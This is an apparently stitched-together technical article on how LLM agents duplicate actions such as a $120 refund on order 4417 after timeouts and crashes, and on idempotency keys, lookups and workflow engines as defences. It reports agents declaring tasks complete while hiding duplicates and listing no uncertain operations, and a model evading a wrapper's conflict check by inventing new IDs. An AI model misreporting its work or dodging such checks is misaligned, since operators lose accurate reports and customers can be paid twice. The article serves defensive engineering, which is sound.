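A `conversationId` refers to a growing list, so if OpenAI stored the results before the request failed, sending them again could add a second copy. The developer should inspect the stored items first. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Incorrect behavior of Conversation API with MCP Approval output item*, describes a related failure. After a developer sent approvals to a stored conversation, the API returned a 400 error for a "duplicate item". The post traces the error to how the code built the input for those approvals.

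If the stored conversation contains duplicates, a program that keeps a local copy of the history can use it to start a new conversation or switch providers. Pydantic AI does part of this automatically with OpenAI's response IDs. It continues from a stored response only if the earlier messages are unchanged, and otherwise sends the full history.

When a paused run uses an SDK session, OpenAI tells developers to pass the same session when resuming the run. The SDK then appends the resumed turn to that session without preparing the input again. OpenAI also says to treat an approval as part of the paused run, not as a new user turn, which keeps the history and stored IDs consistent.

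Duplicates can also arise when two parts of a framework both supply the history. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a handoff workflow passes a conversation from one agent to another. *Python: Fix duplicate tool_calls messages in HandoffBuilder with tool approval* (moonbox3, 2026) explains why resuming such a workflow after an approval caused a 400 error (issue 4411). The workflow supplied the whole conversation and a separate history component also loaded the stored messages, so OpenAI's API received a second copy of the tool calls without matching results.

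The proposed fix replaced that component with one that neither loads nor saves messages. A reviewer objected that this would prevent an agent from saving its conversations to disk. moonbox3 closed the proposal on 4 March 2026, and the team planned to change the handoff logic instead. Later that month, *Python: Fix duplicate messages in Handoff workflow* (LEDazzio01, 2026) traced another report to the same cause. In that report, a refund agent had received 18 messages when the user expected nine. LEDazzio01 proposed much the same fix, with a test that records the messages sent to the model and checks for duplicates. Developers can run a similar test on their own agents in any framework.

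Duplicate messages don't move any money. But a model that sees two refund calls for order 4417 may tell the customer to expect $240.

Microsoft's documentation describes a setting, `require_per_service_call_history_persistence`, that saves the local history after each model call. If the run is already tied to a conversation that the provider stores, the framework raises an error instead of mixing the two histories, according to the documentation.

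At failure point 4, the setting may leave the refund's result out of the local history. It is meant to keep that history in line with what the provider would have stored, and a provider that returned a 503 may never have stored the result. Before relying on the setting for payments, developers should make a model request fail after a harmless tool call and check whether the tool's result is in the local history. If it isn't, the program needs to save tool results separately.

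## How to recover when the outcome of an action is unknown

At failure points 2 and 3, the agent's records can't show whether the customer received the $120, so the program has to work out whether it can safely send the refund again.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out when a program may repeat an action after a timeout. One of two conditions has to hold:

- The service guarantees that repeating the request under the same idempotency key has no further effect.
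- Evidence shows that the first request ended without an effect and can't take effect later.

A search that finds no refund meets neither condition, because an empty result fits all three cases in this table. The totals apply the scoring in *RetryBench* to order 4417:

| What the program does after an empty search | First request never ran | First request still in progress | Refund paid but not yet visible |
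|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats with the original key | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| Repeats without a key, or with a new one | $120 | $240 | $240 |
| Doesn't repeat | $0 | $120 | $120 |

Only the first row is right in every column, so a program should repeat with the original key if it can. Otherwise it has to work down this list:

| Option | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Repeat with the same key | A service that enforces keys and still remembers this one |
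| 2. Read the service's records | A lookup for this kind of action, with enough detail to recognise the right entry |
| 3. Wait and read again | A known limit on how long a request can stay in progress and how long its effect takes to appear |
| 4. Ask a person | Someone with better evidence than the program has |
| 5. Stop and report uncertainty | Nothing from the service |

### Repeating the request with the same key

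Li proves that the first option works if the service honours keys. Suppose the program sent the refund under a key and got a timeout. It resends the request under the same key until the service confirms the refund. The service pays at most one request with that key, even if the original is still in progress, and the retries continue until one is confirmed. The customer therefore receives exactly $120, whatever happened to the first request.

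The proof rests on assumptions that real services meet only in part:

- **The first request carried the key.** A key added on the second attempt can't protect against the first.
- **The service remembers the key for long enough.** Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to repeat an unresolved request only within 24 hours, because Stripe may delete the key after that and treat a repeat as a new request. The payment company Nuvei keeps keys for fifteen minutes. If a clerk finds the failed run after lunch, repeating it under the original key could issue a second refund.
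- **A confirmation eventually arrives.** In version 1 of its API, Stripe saves a 500 error and returns it for every repeat under that key, even if the refund went through. Repeating until confirmed would then never end. Version 2 instead tries to finish the failed work and returns an updated response, according to Stripe.

A service that keeps keys only briefly can pay twice even when the retry is sent quickly. Suppose the service deletes each key after fifteen minutes. If a retry pays the $120 at 12:01 and the delayed original request reaches the key check at 12:30, the key is gone and the service may pay again.

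If Stripe returns a 409 error because the first request is still running, the program should wait and repeat the request with the same key, since a new key could start a second refund. After the 24 hours, Stripe advises against repeating the request with the old key or a new one. The developer should look up the refund, check the dashboard and the event messages Stripe sends, and contact support if the outcome is still unclear.

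Li's experiments with simulated services show that a retry is less likely to duplicate an action when the first request had a key and the retry reuses it. Agents repeated a late request under its original key 432 times without creating a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of the repeats created a duplicate. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, and both duplicated the action.

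Models can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues told models that a software task, such as publishing a release, had timed out and that a search had found nothing. They gave the models the original key and explained that reusing it was safe. Some prompts also included a second key that offered no protection. When this key was labeled "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 10 of 40 decisions and retried with the wrong one in 11. When it was labeled "Alternative key string", Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40. With three more wordings of each kind, Luna chose correctly in 27 of 120 decisions for the first kind and 113 of 120 for the second.

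GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the right key every time with the original wordings. The test covered only four tasks, with reasoning switched off and a single decision in each run, so it doesn't show how often models reuse the right key in practice. The program should save the key before the first attempt and attach it to every retry, so the model never has to choose one.

### Reading the service's records

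If the program has no usable key, it can search for the refund. The customer may have returned two items at $120 each, so the program has to identify the right refund. Stripe lets the caller attach metadata to a refund, so the program can include the conversation ID and tool call ID when it creates the refund and search for both later. If it finds a match, it saves the details as the tool result and continues as at failure point 4.

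Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested how much such a check helps. Their tool wrapper checks the records after an unclear error. The check can show that the change is there, show that it's missing, or be inconclusive. The wrapper repeats the call, with the same key, only if the change is missing.

The study covered 300 runs with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks. The first was to activate a customer's account and send a welcome message, and the second was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second. The comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the plain agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out keys.

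A separate run of the customer task tested the parts of the wrapper:

| Version | Runs that succeeded | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Checks, never retries | about 80% | 20% |
| Checks, then retries if the change is missing | about 72% | about 28% |

Most of the benefit came from checking. Retrying after the check added no benefit here and gave each agent another chance to create a duplicate.

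Some services let the program check and retry in a single request. Wix, for example, lets a refund request include the amount refunded so far. This works even if the first request arrives late, because both copies give the figure as $0 and whichever arrives second fails. Wix also allows only one pending refund per charge, which prevents a duplicate before the first refund counts towards the total. The retry has to repeat the original figure. If the first refund had gone through, code that looks up the latest total before each attempt would send $120 on the retry, and Wix would accept it as a new refund. An error about the figure doesn't prove that the first request succeeded, because another clerk may have refunded a different item on the same order.

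### How often agents duplicate an action

Li's sandbox, LIMBO, tests how well agents cope when their records don't show an action's outcome. It simulates six services: social media, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Its twelve fault modes cover lost responses, late requests, misleading errors, half-finished batches and ordinary outages. Nine models from five providers worked on tasks in a minimal agent loop, and some also ran in three production agent programs (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). Li graded 25,930 episodes against a complete list of what had happened in the services.

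These are the duplicate rates in the minimal loop, without added safeguards. Li left the ninth model out of the pooled figures because it completed only part of the test.

| Fault | What the agent sees | Six leading models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action ran but the response got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action ran but the service returned a 500 error | Error | 8% | 47% |
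| The request takes effect 90 seconds after it was sent | Timeout | 56% | 70% and 71% |
| The network delivers one request twice | Success | 74% | 75% each |

LIMBO's refund tool only makes full refunds, so a repeated refund fails. The partial refund on order 4417 is more like LIMBO's emails and tickets, where each successful request creates another email or ticket.

When a response was lost, the leading models usually checked the records, found that the action had run, and continued. This check fails when the request itself is delayed, because the action is not yet in the records when the agent looks. When a request is delivered twice, the agent has no reason to check, and only an idempotency key sent with the first request can prevent the duplicate.

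The agents rarely reported the problem. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 episodes in this part of the study that produced a duplicate. In 80%, it also listed no operations as uncertain, although the reporting form had a place for them. A program should therefore write the list of uncertain actions from its own log.

### Why reading back can't guarantee exactly once

Li proves that the failures with late requests are unavoidable for a program that relies on reading alone. Suppose that the refund request times out, the service takes no keys, and the program always settles the matter within *T* = 10 minutes. New refunds appear in the service's list after a lag of *λ* = 2 minutes. Consider two cases:

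1. The original request got lost. The program can complete the refund only by sending another request, so it does this by minute 10.
2. The original request pays out *δ* = 13 minutes after the timeout. Until minute 15, every search returns the same empty list as in the first case.

At minute 10 the program has the same information in both cases, so it sends another refund in both. In the second case the original refund then pays out at minute 13, and the customer has $240.

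In general, if a program is certain to finish the job within *T* when the request is lost, it is certain to duplicate the action when *δ* > *T* + *λ*. Li's condition is stricter than necessary, since *δ* + *λ* > *T* is enough. For example, with the same two-minute lag, a refund that paid out at minute 9 would still be missing from the list at minute 10.

The proof assumes that a repeat has a further effect, that the service has no keys, and that *δ* has no known limit. It also assumes that the program must always complete the refund and gets information only from responses and searches. Each of the remaining options drops one of these assumptions.

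### Waiting before reading again

If the service guarantees that a request finishes or fails within some time limit, the program can wait for that limit plus the lag before reading the records. An empty result then proves that the refund didn't happen, so the program can send it again. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

In one set of tests, late requests took effect after 90 seconds. Assuming a maximum delay of 60 seconds gave exactly one effect in 43% of episodes, and assuming 120 seconds gave 99%. In another set, the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours. Assuming a maximum of five minutes gave exactly one effect in 67% of episodes. Assuming an hour raised this to 84%, but the average episode took 50 simulated minutes. When every action had a key, attached by software, 94% of episodes had exactly one effect and the average episode took 1.5 minutes.

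In the main experiment, 123 agents without such a rule chose to wait at least a minute before repeating a late request, and all of them created a duplicate. Almost all were using lookups with a lag, and they counted the lag from the error. For example, an email that goes out at 90 seconds appears in LIMBO's Sent folder two minutes later, at 210 seconds. The timeout comes before the email goes out, so an agent that waits two minutes from the timeout searches too early.

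The delay can also arise on the agent's own machine. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes stopping Crewroom, an agent program Joshi built, during a 30-second command. Crewroom immediately recorded the command as aborted, but in all three trials the command kept running and made its change. A restarted program should make sure that no process from the failed run is still running before it reads the payment service's records.

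### Asking a person, or stopping

Asking a person helps only if they can find out more than the program can. A clerk who opens the payment dashboard a minute after the timeout sees the same empty list that the program does. Support staff at the payment company may be able to confirm that the request ended.

LIMBO's results support asking an operator. The leading models duplicated 13% of the actions they had no way to look up, compared with 28% to 31% of non-idempotent actions with a lookup. They asked a simulated operator in 87% of cases without a lookup, but usually trusted the lookup's result when they had one. Real operators will be less reliable than LIMBO's, which always answers truthfully and takes 15 simulated minutes, by which time a request that lands after 90 seconds has taken effect.

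If nobody can find out whether the refund went through, the program should not repeat it and should record its outcome as unknown. Joshi gives two ways to do this. The program can insert a result that reads "outcome unknown, check before repeating", or it can refuse new messages in the conversation until a person has resolved the matter. Refusing messages is safer for a refund because a model may ignore the note.

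If an agent stops instead of retrying, the action may never happen, and tests with late requests don't measure that risk. In LIMBO, agents that never repeated a late request almost always ended with exactly one effect, because the original did arrive. If the original refund request had been lost, not repeating it would have left the customer without the $120. Someone therefore has to be responsible for working through the list of unresolved refunds.

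### The model, the agent software or the service

The safeguard could sit in any of three places, and the evidence favours different places for different faults. When the agent can learn the outcome by reading the records, a better model helps most. In Li's main experiment, the choice of model accounts for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates on these faults. But avoiding duplicates also depends partly on instructions. Each task ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once, and when Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates on these faults rose from 12% to 22%.

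Even the order of the options can affect a model's decision. In the other half of *RetryBench*'s 1,728 decisions, where the models had no key to use, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was listed first. Liu and colleagues don't argue that either rate is better, but the order of options in a prompt shouldn't affect whether an agent retries a payment.

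Swapping one agent program for another made little difference in LIMBO. The three production programs duplicated actions in 27% to 30% of episodes, against 26% for the minimal loop. What the software does after an error matters more:

- **Automatic retries did harm.** Software that repeated every timed-out request before the model saw the error cut the share of episodes with exactly one effect from 72% to 50%.
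- **A guard helped a weak model.** Li's guard attached keys where the service took them, checked the records before a repeat and blocked repeats it couldn't check. It raised the weakest of four models from 59% to 76%.
- **The same guard misled a strong model.** It told GPT-6 Sol that it would check before any repeat. The model then asked the operator less often, and its duplicates on late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

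Software on the agent's side is also limited in what it can achieve. Li tested an ideal version that could detect requests still in progress, which no real program can do. It reached 87%, and nearly all of its remaining duplicates came from double delivery to services without keys.

Changing the service had the largest effect. When Li let every non-idempotent action accept a key, agents used one in 98% of episodes with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Late requests fell from 61% to 9% and double delivery from 74% to 7%.

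Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found much the same with different tasks in *UndoBench*. They cut off the service's response after an action had taken effect, and counted recoveries only among runs that had succeeded when repeated without the fault. Two commercial models recovered in 33.20% of these runs when the agent sent keys but most services ignored them. When every service enforced keys, the models recovered in 97.24% and created no duplicates. Most of the remaining failures were empty or invalid model replies.

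Keys don't help much when an action stops halfway, such as a deployment that has started a new server but not moved any traffic to it. Sah and colleagues tested four workflows of this kind, and agents with keys never recovered. Agents that checked the records before acting recovered in 26% of runs, all on the one workflow whose records showed the half-finished state in a form the agent could continue from. The other three workflows would have needed a way to repair or undo the first half.

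All of these studies used simulated services, so the percentages won't carry over to a real payment company. The argument for keys doesn't depend on those percentages, because it follows from Li's proofs. For refunds, the service should enforce the guarantee, and the agent software should save the key and send it every time. The model then needs to use its judgement only for services without that protection, and even there the software should block a repeat it can't justify.

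Most developers can't change the services they use, so the right response depends on what each one offers:

| Type of service | What to do after an unknown outcome | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Enforces keys, and the first request had one | Repeat with the same key and arguments | When the key may have expired, or the service keeps returning a saved error. Then read the records. |
| Accepts a condition, such as the amount already refunded | Repeat with the original figure | On a mismatch. Read the records to see which refund caused it. |
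| Action is naturally idempotent, such as a full refund | Repeat | On "already refunded". Confirm that the earlier refund was this one. |
| No keys, but a lookup and a published time limit | Wait for the limit plus the lag, then read. Repeat only if the action is missing. | If the lookup fails or its answer is unclear. Ask a person. |
| No keys, and a lookup without a time limit | Read the records. Save the result if the action is there. | If the action is missing. Ask a person before any repeat. |
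| No keys and no lookup, as with some email services | Ask a person, or accept the risk if a second copy does little harm | If nobody can find out. Record the outcome as unknown. |
| Action has several parts and may be half done | Read the state of each part and complete only what is missing | If the records don't show every part. Ask a person. |

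## How to identify an action so that a repeat is recognised

An idempotency key prevents a second refund only if both requests carry the same key. Ordinary retry code resends a stored request, so the key stays the same. A restarted agent may instead have the model write the request again. The new request may still be for $120 on order 4417, but with a new tool call ID, a differently worded reason or a new reference number. The payment service then cannot match it to the first.

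### How a restored agent gets past a duplicate check

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 to Bob. The model makes up a reference number for the transfer, which the bank uses to detect duplicates. After the transfer, a malformed response from another tool crashes the agent. The framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the model makes up a different reference number, so the bank doesn't detect the duplicate and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

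Zheng and colleagues tested this on Claude Code, a coding agent, with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All ten runs that restored a checkpoint duplicated the transfer, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The comparison links the duplicates to the restore but doesn't show how often they happen in practice. The checkpoint always came just before the transfer, and the model chose the reference number. If the program had saved that number and sent it again, the bank's check should have caught the duplicate.

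A program can't count on a model to repeat a call exactly after a restore. Even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output, rounding differences in the hardware can change the text. Zheng and colleagues go further and conclude that agents "inevitably" produce different calls, but ten trials with one model can't establish that, and a model may well repeat an order number and an amount exactly.

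A survey of twelve agent products suggests that repeated actions are a common complaint. It lists at least 45 reported issues and finds no product that enforces exactly-once execution of tool calls. The reports include emails that CrewAI sent again, repeated charges after retries in n8n, and a Claude Code tool that ran again after the user approved it. LangGraph had the most reports, with at least eight. These counts aren't failure rates, since widely used products attract more reports. Some reports also describe different problems, such as the LiveKit one, which is about duplicate model requests and doubled token costs.

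### IDs chosen by the model

A developer could require the model to supply an ID with every action and to reuse that ID when it repeats the action. Trofimov and Novikov tried this in a small pilot, using failures from their study of AppWorld.

The main study started from 13,988 recorded runs. In 1,897 cases, a block of code failed after at least one write (a call that changes data). In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued those writes again. Trofimov and Novikov replayed a sample of 200 failures and compared copies of the databases, which confirmed that part of the block had taken effect in 145. They estimate that 24.6% of such failures lead to a harmful recovery (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

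That estimate is a poor guide to current models. One configuration of gpt-oss-20b accounted for 77 of the 143 cases with a known outcome, and only nine of the 200 sampled failures came from models released in 2026. Nearly all the confirmed cases also involved AppWorld's shopping app.

In the pilot, Trofimov and Novikov replayed 17 of the failures and let gpt-oss-20b continue from each one. A wrapper around the tools ran any call whose ID was new. If the model repeated an ID, the wrapper returned the stored result, or reported a conflict if the arguments had changed.

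| Condition | Continuations | With a harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 17 | 6 |
| The model supplies IDs, but the wrapper only observes | 17 | 6 or 7 (one label is disputed) |
| The wrapper enforces the IDs | 17 | 5 |
| As above, with correct IDs already set for the failed block | 10 | 4 |
| The wrapper enforces the IDs and rejects writes that bypass it | 17 | 7 |

Differences of one or two cases could easily be noise. The IDs also couldn't prevent some of the harm, because an ID can't stop a model from ordering the wrong product the first time. The model's use of the IDs is more informative. In the condition with correct IDs, the wrapper reported three conflicts when the model repeated finished work, and each time the model got around the conflict by using a new ID.

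The pilot used one prompt and one fairly small model, so a better prompt or a stronger model might help. But the problem isn't confined to that model. *When to Cross the Rubicon* (Mohammadi et al., 2026), which Trofimov and Novikov cite, reports new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries.

Supplying the key in the prompt isn't a complete fix either. In one version of the test by Liu and colleagues, the prompt included both the valid key and an unrelated one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 15 of 20 decisions when it was called "key-B", but in only 7 of 20 when it was called "key-A".

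### A hash of the call's content

The program can instead calculate an ID from the call itself. A hash function turns the tool name and arguments into a short value, and the same name and arguments always produce the same value. If the model proposes the refund again as call_c with identical arguments, its hash matches that of the original call.

If the model changes the reason from "item returned" to "returned item", a hash of all the arguments changes too. The developer can leave such fields out of the hash. AWS describes hashing either a whole event or a chosen part of it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a design for business software in which each tool lists the fields that make up its key, and a repeat within 24 hours returns the stored result.

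For order 4417, the developer might choose to hash the order number and the amount. If the customer then returns a second item that also cost $120, the hash is the same, and the program withholds a refund that the customer is owed.

Trofimov and Novikov measured both sides of this trade-off. For each harmful write in the 30 harmful recoveries, they checked whether an earlier successful call had the same content. They then counted how many writes that the task required would also have matched, across all the confirmed cases:

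| What the comparison covers | Harmful writes matched, of 132 | Recoveries with every harmful write matched, of 30 | Required writes also matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arguments except login details | 100 | 14 | 250 |
| The same, without six optional flags | 104 | 16 | 254 |
| Only the target, quantities and amounts | 118 | 18 | 254 |

The required writes occurred in 30 cases, 23 of which involved no harm. For example, an agent emptied the cart after the shop rejected an order, then had to add the same product again. A content check would have treated the second addition as a duplicate.

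Every required write that was wrongly matched was an addition to a shopping cart, so the check may make fewer of these errors on other kinds of action. However, nobody ran the check on a live agent, which might respond to a refusal by changing its arguments and trying again. The figures for harmful writes are therefore upper limits.

Adding the time to the hash allows genuine repeats later, but it creates another gap. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate their key from the agent's ID, the type of action, its content and a "timestamp bucket", which is the time rounded to a fixed interval. Suppose the interval is ten minutes. A refund sent at 11:59 and repeated at 12:01 gets two different keys, and the customer receives $240. If the first request is equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval of length *B*, a repeat after a shorter delay *d* gets a different key with probability

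*d* / *B* = 2 / 10 = 20%.

A longer interval reduces this risk but blocks more intentional repeats. The program can avoid the boundary by calculating the key once and saving it, or by starting the interval at the first request.

Zheng and colleagues propose a looser comparison that would catch repeats whose wording has changed. The program would log every irreversible action, and after a restore a second LLM would compare each new call with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers. If the call meant the same thing as a logged action, the program would return the stored result. If it differed, for example in the recipient, the program would block it until someone explicitly chose to start a new branch. Zheng and colleagues neither built nor tested this design, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call. The model could also mistake a genuine second $120 refund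 for a repeat.

### An ID that the program assigns and saves

The program can also assign the ID itself, saving it before the first request and sending it with every attempt, as Li recommends.

A simple key for call_a combines the run ID and the tool call ID. The tool call ID alone may not be enough, because it isn't guaranteed to be unique across conversations. But the developer has to choose the right run ID, because Pydantic AI gives each resumed run a new one.

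| Event | Key from the current run | Key from the run that proposed the call |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposes call_a in run_1 | None yet | `run_1:call_a`, saved |
| The clerk approves, run_2 refunds $120, and the process dies | `run_2:call_a` | `run_1:call_a` |
| The program tries again from the old history in run_3 | `run_3:call_a` | `run_1:call_a` |
| Total refunded | $240 | $120 |

The mistake is easy to make because `ctx.run_id`, the value a tool function can read most easily, belongs to the current run. According to Pydantic, each saved message also records the run it came from, so the program can read `run_1` from the model's reply. TanStack has the same problem. According to its *Id Map*, approving two tools in sequence results in three run IDs for a single user message, while the thread ID stays the same.

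A conversation or thread ID works just as well as the original run ID. Pydantic uses the caller's conversation ID if there is one, otherwise the one in the message history, and creates a new ID if neither has one. So a developer who rebuilds a history by hand should pass the old ID explicitly.

The key then has to reach the refund function. Pydantic AI lets the caller attach metadata to each approved call:

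```python
# At the approval pause, before anything runs
key = f"{reply.run_id}:{call.tool_call_id}"
save_key(call.tool_call_id, key)

# On every attempt to resume
decisions = DeferredToolResults(
    approvals={"call_a": True, "call_b": True},
    metadata={"call_a": {"key": load_key("call_a")}},
)

@agent.tool(requires_approval=True)
def issue_refund(ctx: RunContext, order: int, amount: int):
    return payments.refund(
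        order, amount,
        idempotency_key=ctx.tool_call_metadata["key"],
    )
```

`save_key` and `load_key` stand for the developer's own database code, which should also store the conversation ID. A good place for the key is the record that stops anyone from using an approval twice, since the program already writes to that record before the refund.

This key stays the same through a crash, a new process and any number of resumed runs, as long as the program still has the model's original reply. But the model may propose the refund again if the program restores a history from before the reply, an automatic repair marks `call_a` as cancelled, or the program trims the refund out of a long conversation. The new call then has the key `run_4:call_c`, so the payment service treats it as a new refund. The same can happen if the model supplies no ID, because Pydantic AI then generates a random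 one, which is lost if the process dies before the program saves the reply.

To recognise call_c as a repeat, the program needs an ID for the reason behind the refund. Most shops open a record when a customer sends an item back. If that record's ID is `return_88`, the program can use `refund:return_88` as the key for both call_a and call_c. Stripe similarly suggests deriving a key from an object such as a shopping cart to prevent double submissions.

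| Event | ID chosen by the model | Hash of order and amount | Original run ID and tool call ID | Return record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program repeats the stored call | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| The model proposes the same refund again | Often new, so $240 | Same | New, so $240 | Same |
| The model proposes it again, but for $100 | Often new, so $220 | New, so $220 | New, so $220 | Same |
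| The customer returns another $120 item | New, if the model treats it as a new action | Same, so the second refund is blocked | New | New |

Using the return record to identify a refund gives the right answer in every row, but only if the program attaches each refund to the right return. If an order has two open returns, someone has to choose between them, and a model could choose wrongly. A further payment on the same return, such as $15 for postage, also needs its own record. If no suitable record exists, the program can create one when the clerk first approves the action, and search for it before allowing another proposal on the same order.

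### What the payment service does with a repeated key

A repeated key only helps if the service handles it as the developer expects. This is how version 1 of Stripe's API treats further requests after the first one has reached the refund code:

| Next request | Stripe's response | Total refunded, if the first succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Same key, same arguments, first request finished | The saved status code and body | $120 |
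| Same key, same arguments, first request still running | A 409 error | $120 |
| Same key, different arguments | An `idempotency_error` | $120 |
| Same key, after Stripe has deleted it | A new refund | $240 |
| New key, same arguments | A new refund | $240 |

When Stripe returns a saved response, it adds the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true`. The program should log this header, because it shows that the request reached Stripe more than once. Stripe saves nothing if the first request fails before the refund code starts, for example because a parameter is invalid or the program has hit a rate limit. The program can then fix the problem and retry with the same key.

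The error for different arguments protects the customer if the model proposes $100 the second time, but it doesn't show that the first refund succeeded. Stripe tells developers to establish that the original request didn't succeed and isn't still running before they send a changed one under a new key. The program should therefore stop at this error instead of passing it to the model, which may try a new ID, as gpt-oss-20b did in the pilot.

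Small differences between requests can trigger the same error. If the program includes the tool call ID in the refund's metadata, the requests for call_a and call_c differ even when the key and the amount match, so Stripe returns an error instead of the result of the first refund. The program should save the complete first request with its key and resend it unchanged.

The draft standard by Jena and colleagues recommends a 422 error when a key is reused with a different request, but it lets a service compare only selected fields. If a service ignored the amount, a request for $100 that reused a key could return the saved response to an earlier request for $120. The program should therefore compare the amount in the response with the amount the clerk approved.

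Stripe's software libraries can generate keys automatically, but each key covers only the retries within one library call. After a crash, the restarted program makes a new call with a new key, so the automatic keys don't protect against repeating the action. Stripe tells developers to create and save their own key if they retry across process restarts.

Keys must also fit the service's length limit, which is 255 characters for Stripe and 100 for Chargebee, a billing service. A standard 36-character random run ID plus `:call_a` is 43 characters, which fits both. Stripe warns against putting personal details such as email addresses in a key. Jena and colleagues warn that on a badly built service, one client might guess another's key and read the stored response. A readable key such as `refund:return_88` is easy to guess, so the developer could save a random key in the return record instead.

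Chargebee keeps keys for 30 minutes. Version 2 of Stripe's API recognises a repeat for 30 days, according to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, but most of Stripe's API is still in version 1, which has a 24-hour limit. The program should save the time of the first request with the key, so that recovery code can check whether repeating the request is still safe.

The program's own database can keep the key for as long as the developer likes. If it allows only one row per key, the database rejects a repeat that arrives three days later, before the repeat reaches a payment service that no longer stores the first refund's key.

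## What workflow engines and transactions add

So far, developers have had to build most of the safeguards themselves: saving each result, storing keys and locking conversations. Workflow engines do much of this automatically. They handle failure points 4 and 5 well because they save the refund's result before the next model request. At failure points 2 and 3, they need the same support from the payment service as any other program.

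### How Temporal resumes a program

A Temporal program has two parts. The workflow is the code that decides what to do next, such as the agent loop. Activities are functions that interact with outside systems, such as those that call the model, issue the refund or send the email. Processes called workers run both parts. A separate server keeps the event history, which Temporal describes as a complete log of what has happened to the workflow.

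If a worker dies while running workflow code, the server waits for a timeout, ten seconds by default, and then gives the work to another worker. According to Temporal, the new worker runs the workflow code again with its original input. When the code calls an activity that has a recorded result, the worker uses that result instead of running the activity again. After the worker reaches the end of the recorded history, it runs activities normally.

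Replay works only if the workflow code is deterministic, meaning that the same input and recorded results always lead to the same calls. If the code reads the clock and skips emails after 5 p.m., the first run could send an email at 4:59 that a replay at 5:01 would skip. The replay would then no longer match the history. Developers therefore put anything unpredictable, including model requests, into activities.

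Recording the model's replies is a large benefit for an agent. After a crash, the worker reuses the recorded reply, so call_a keeps the same ID and arguments. This avoids the changed reference numbers that Zheng and colleagues saw after a restore.

Changing the code while a run is waiting can break replay. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) explains that Temporal, DBOS and Restate all match recorded calls by their position in the sequence. If a clerk takes three days to approve the refund and the developer adds a fraud check before the refund during that time, the new code's calls no longer match the recorded ones. The developer can declare the change compatible, but the engine can't check whether it is.

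### Order 4417 on Temporal

Suppose retries are on and the payment service doesn't use idempotency keys. The outcome depends on when the worker dies:

| When the worker dies | What the history contains | What happens next | Total refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the clerk is deciding | The model's reply with both calls | A new worker waits for the decision | $120, after approval |
| After approval, before the refund request | The approval and a scheduled refund, without a result | A worker runs the refund | $120 |
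| After the payment, before reporting it | The approval and a scheduled refund, without a result | A worker runs the refund again | $240 |
| During the closing model request | The results of the refund and the email | A worker repeats only the model request | $120 |

Two independent tests support the favourable rows. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) describes replacing the worker while a run waited for approval. The new worker rebuilt the run from its history and finished it without asking the agent to decide again. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) ran an activity before an approval pause and then forced a full replay. The activity took effect only once, whereas LangGraph repeats an action that comes before an `interrupt()` in the same node.

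Khan also found that an activity that ran past its time limit still took effect after the workflow had received a timeout error. Khan allowed only one attempt per activity. With retries on, Temporal could have started a second refund while the first was still running. A cancelled activity also took effect unless it regularly reported to the server, because Temporal uses those reports to tell an activity to stop. When the workflow started an approval wait and another activity in parallel, the activity didn't wait for the decision. A workflow that needs the refund approved before it sends the email has to run the approval wait and the email in sequence.

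To avoid paying $240, the developer can limit the refund to one attempt, as in AWS's at-most-once mode. If the service accepts idempotency keys, the workflow can instead create a key and pass it to the refund activity as an argument. Temporal records the arguments, so every attempt sends the same key.

Replay restores the workflow code to a state that Temporal describes as "identical to an execution that never crashed", but a customer may still be paid $120 twice if the crash came before the first payment was recorded.

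### DBOS and Restate

Where Temporal uses an event history, DBOS keeps the workflow's state in a database, as *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) notes. This helps when the action is itself a change to that database. Suppose the shop gives the customer $120 in store credit and keeps the balances in its own table. One transaction can then save the credit and the record of the finished step:

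```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO finished_steps (workflow_id, step)
VALUES ('order-4417', 'store-credit');
UPDATE store_credit SET balance = balance + 120
WHERE customer_id = 88;
COMMIT;
```

When one database transaction contains both the credit to an account and the record of the workflow step, a crash leaves either both changes or neither. If the table allows only one row per workflow and step, a second attempt fails at the `INSERT` and the balance stays the same. The developer needs to check that the step's record is part of the transaction, because if the engine saves it afterwards, a crash in between can lead to a second credit.

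A card refund changes the payment company's database, which isn't part of the shop's transaction, so DBOS has the same gap as Temporal there.

The workflow engine Restate records finished steps in a journal and replays it after a crash. It also stores approval requests and their deadlines. If a clerk has an hour to decide and the service restarts after 20 minutes, 40 minutes remain.

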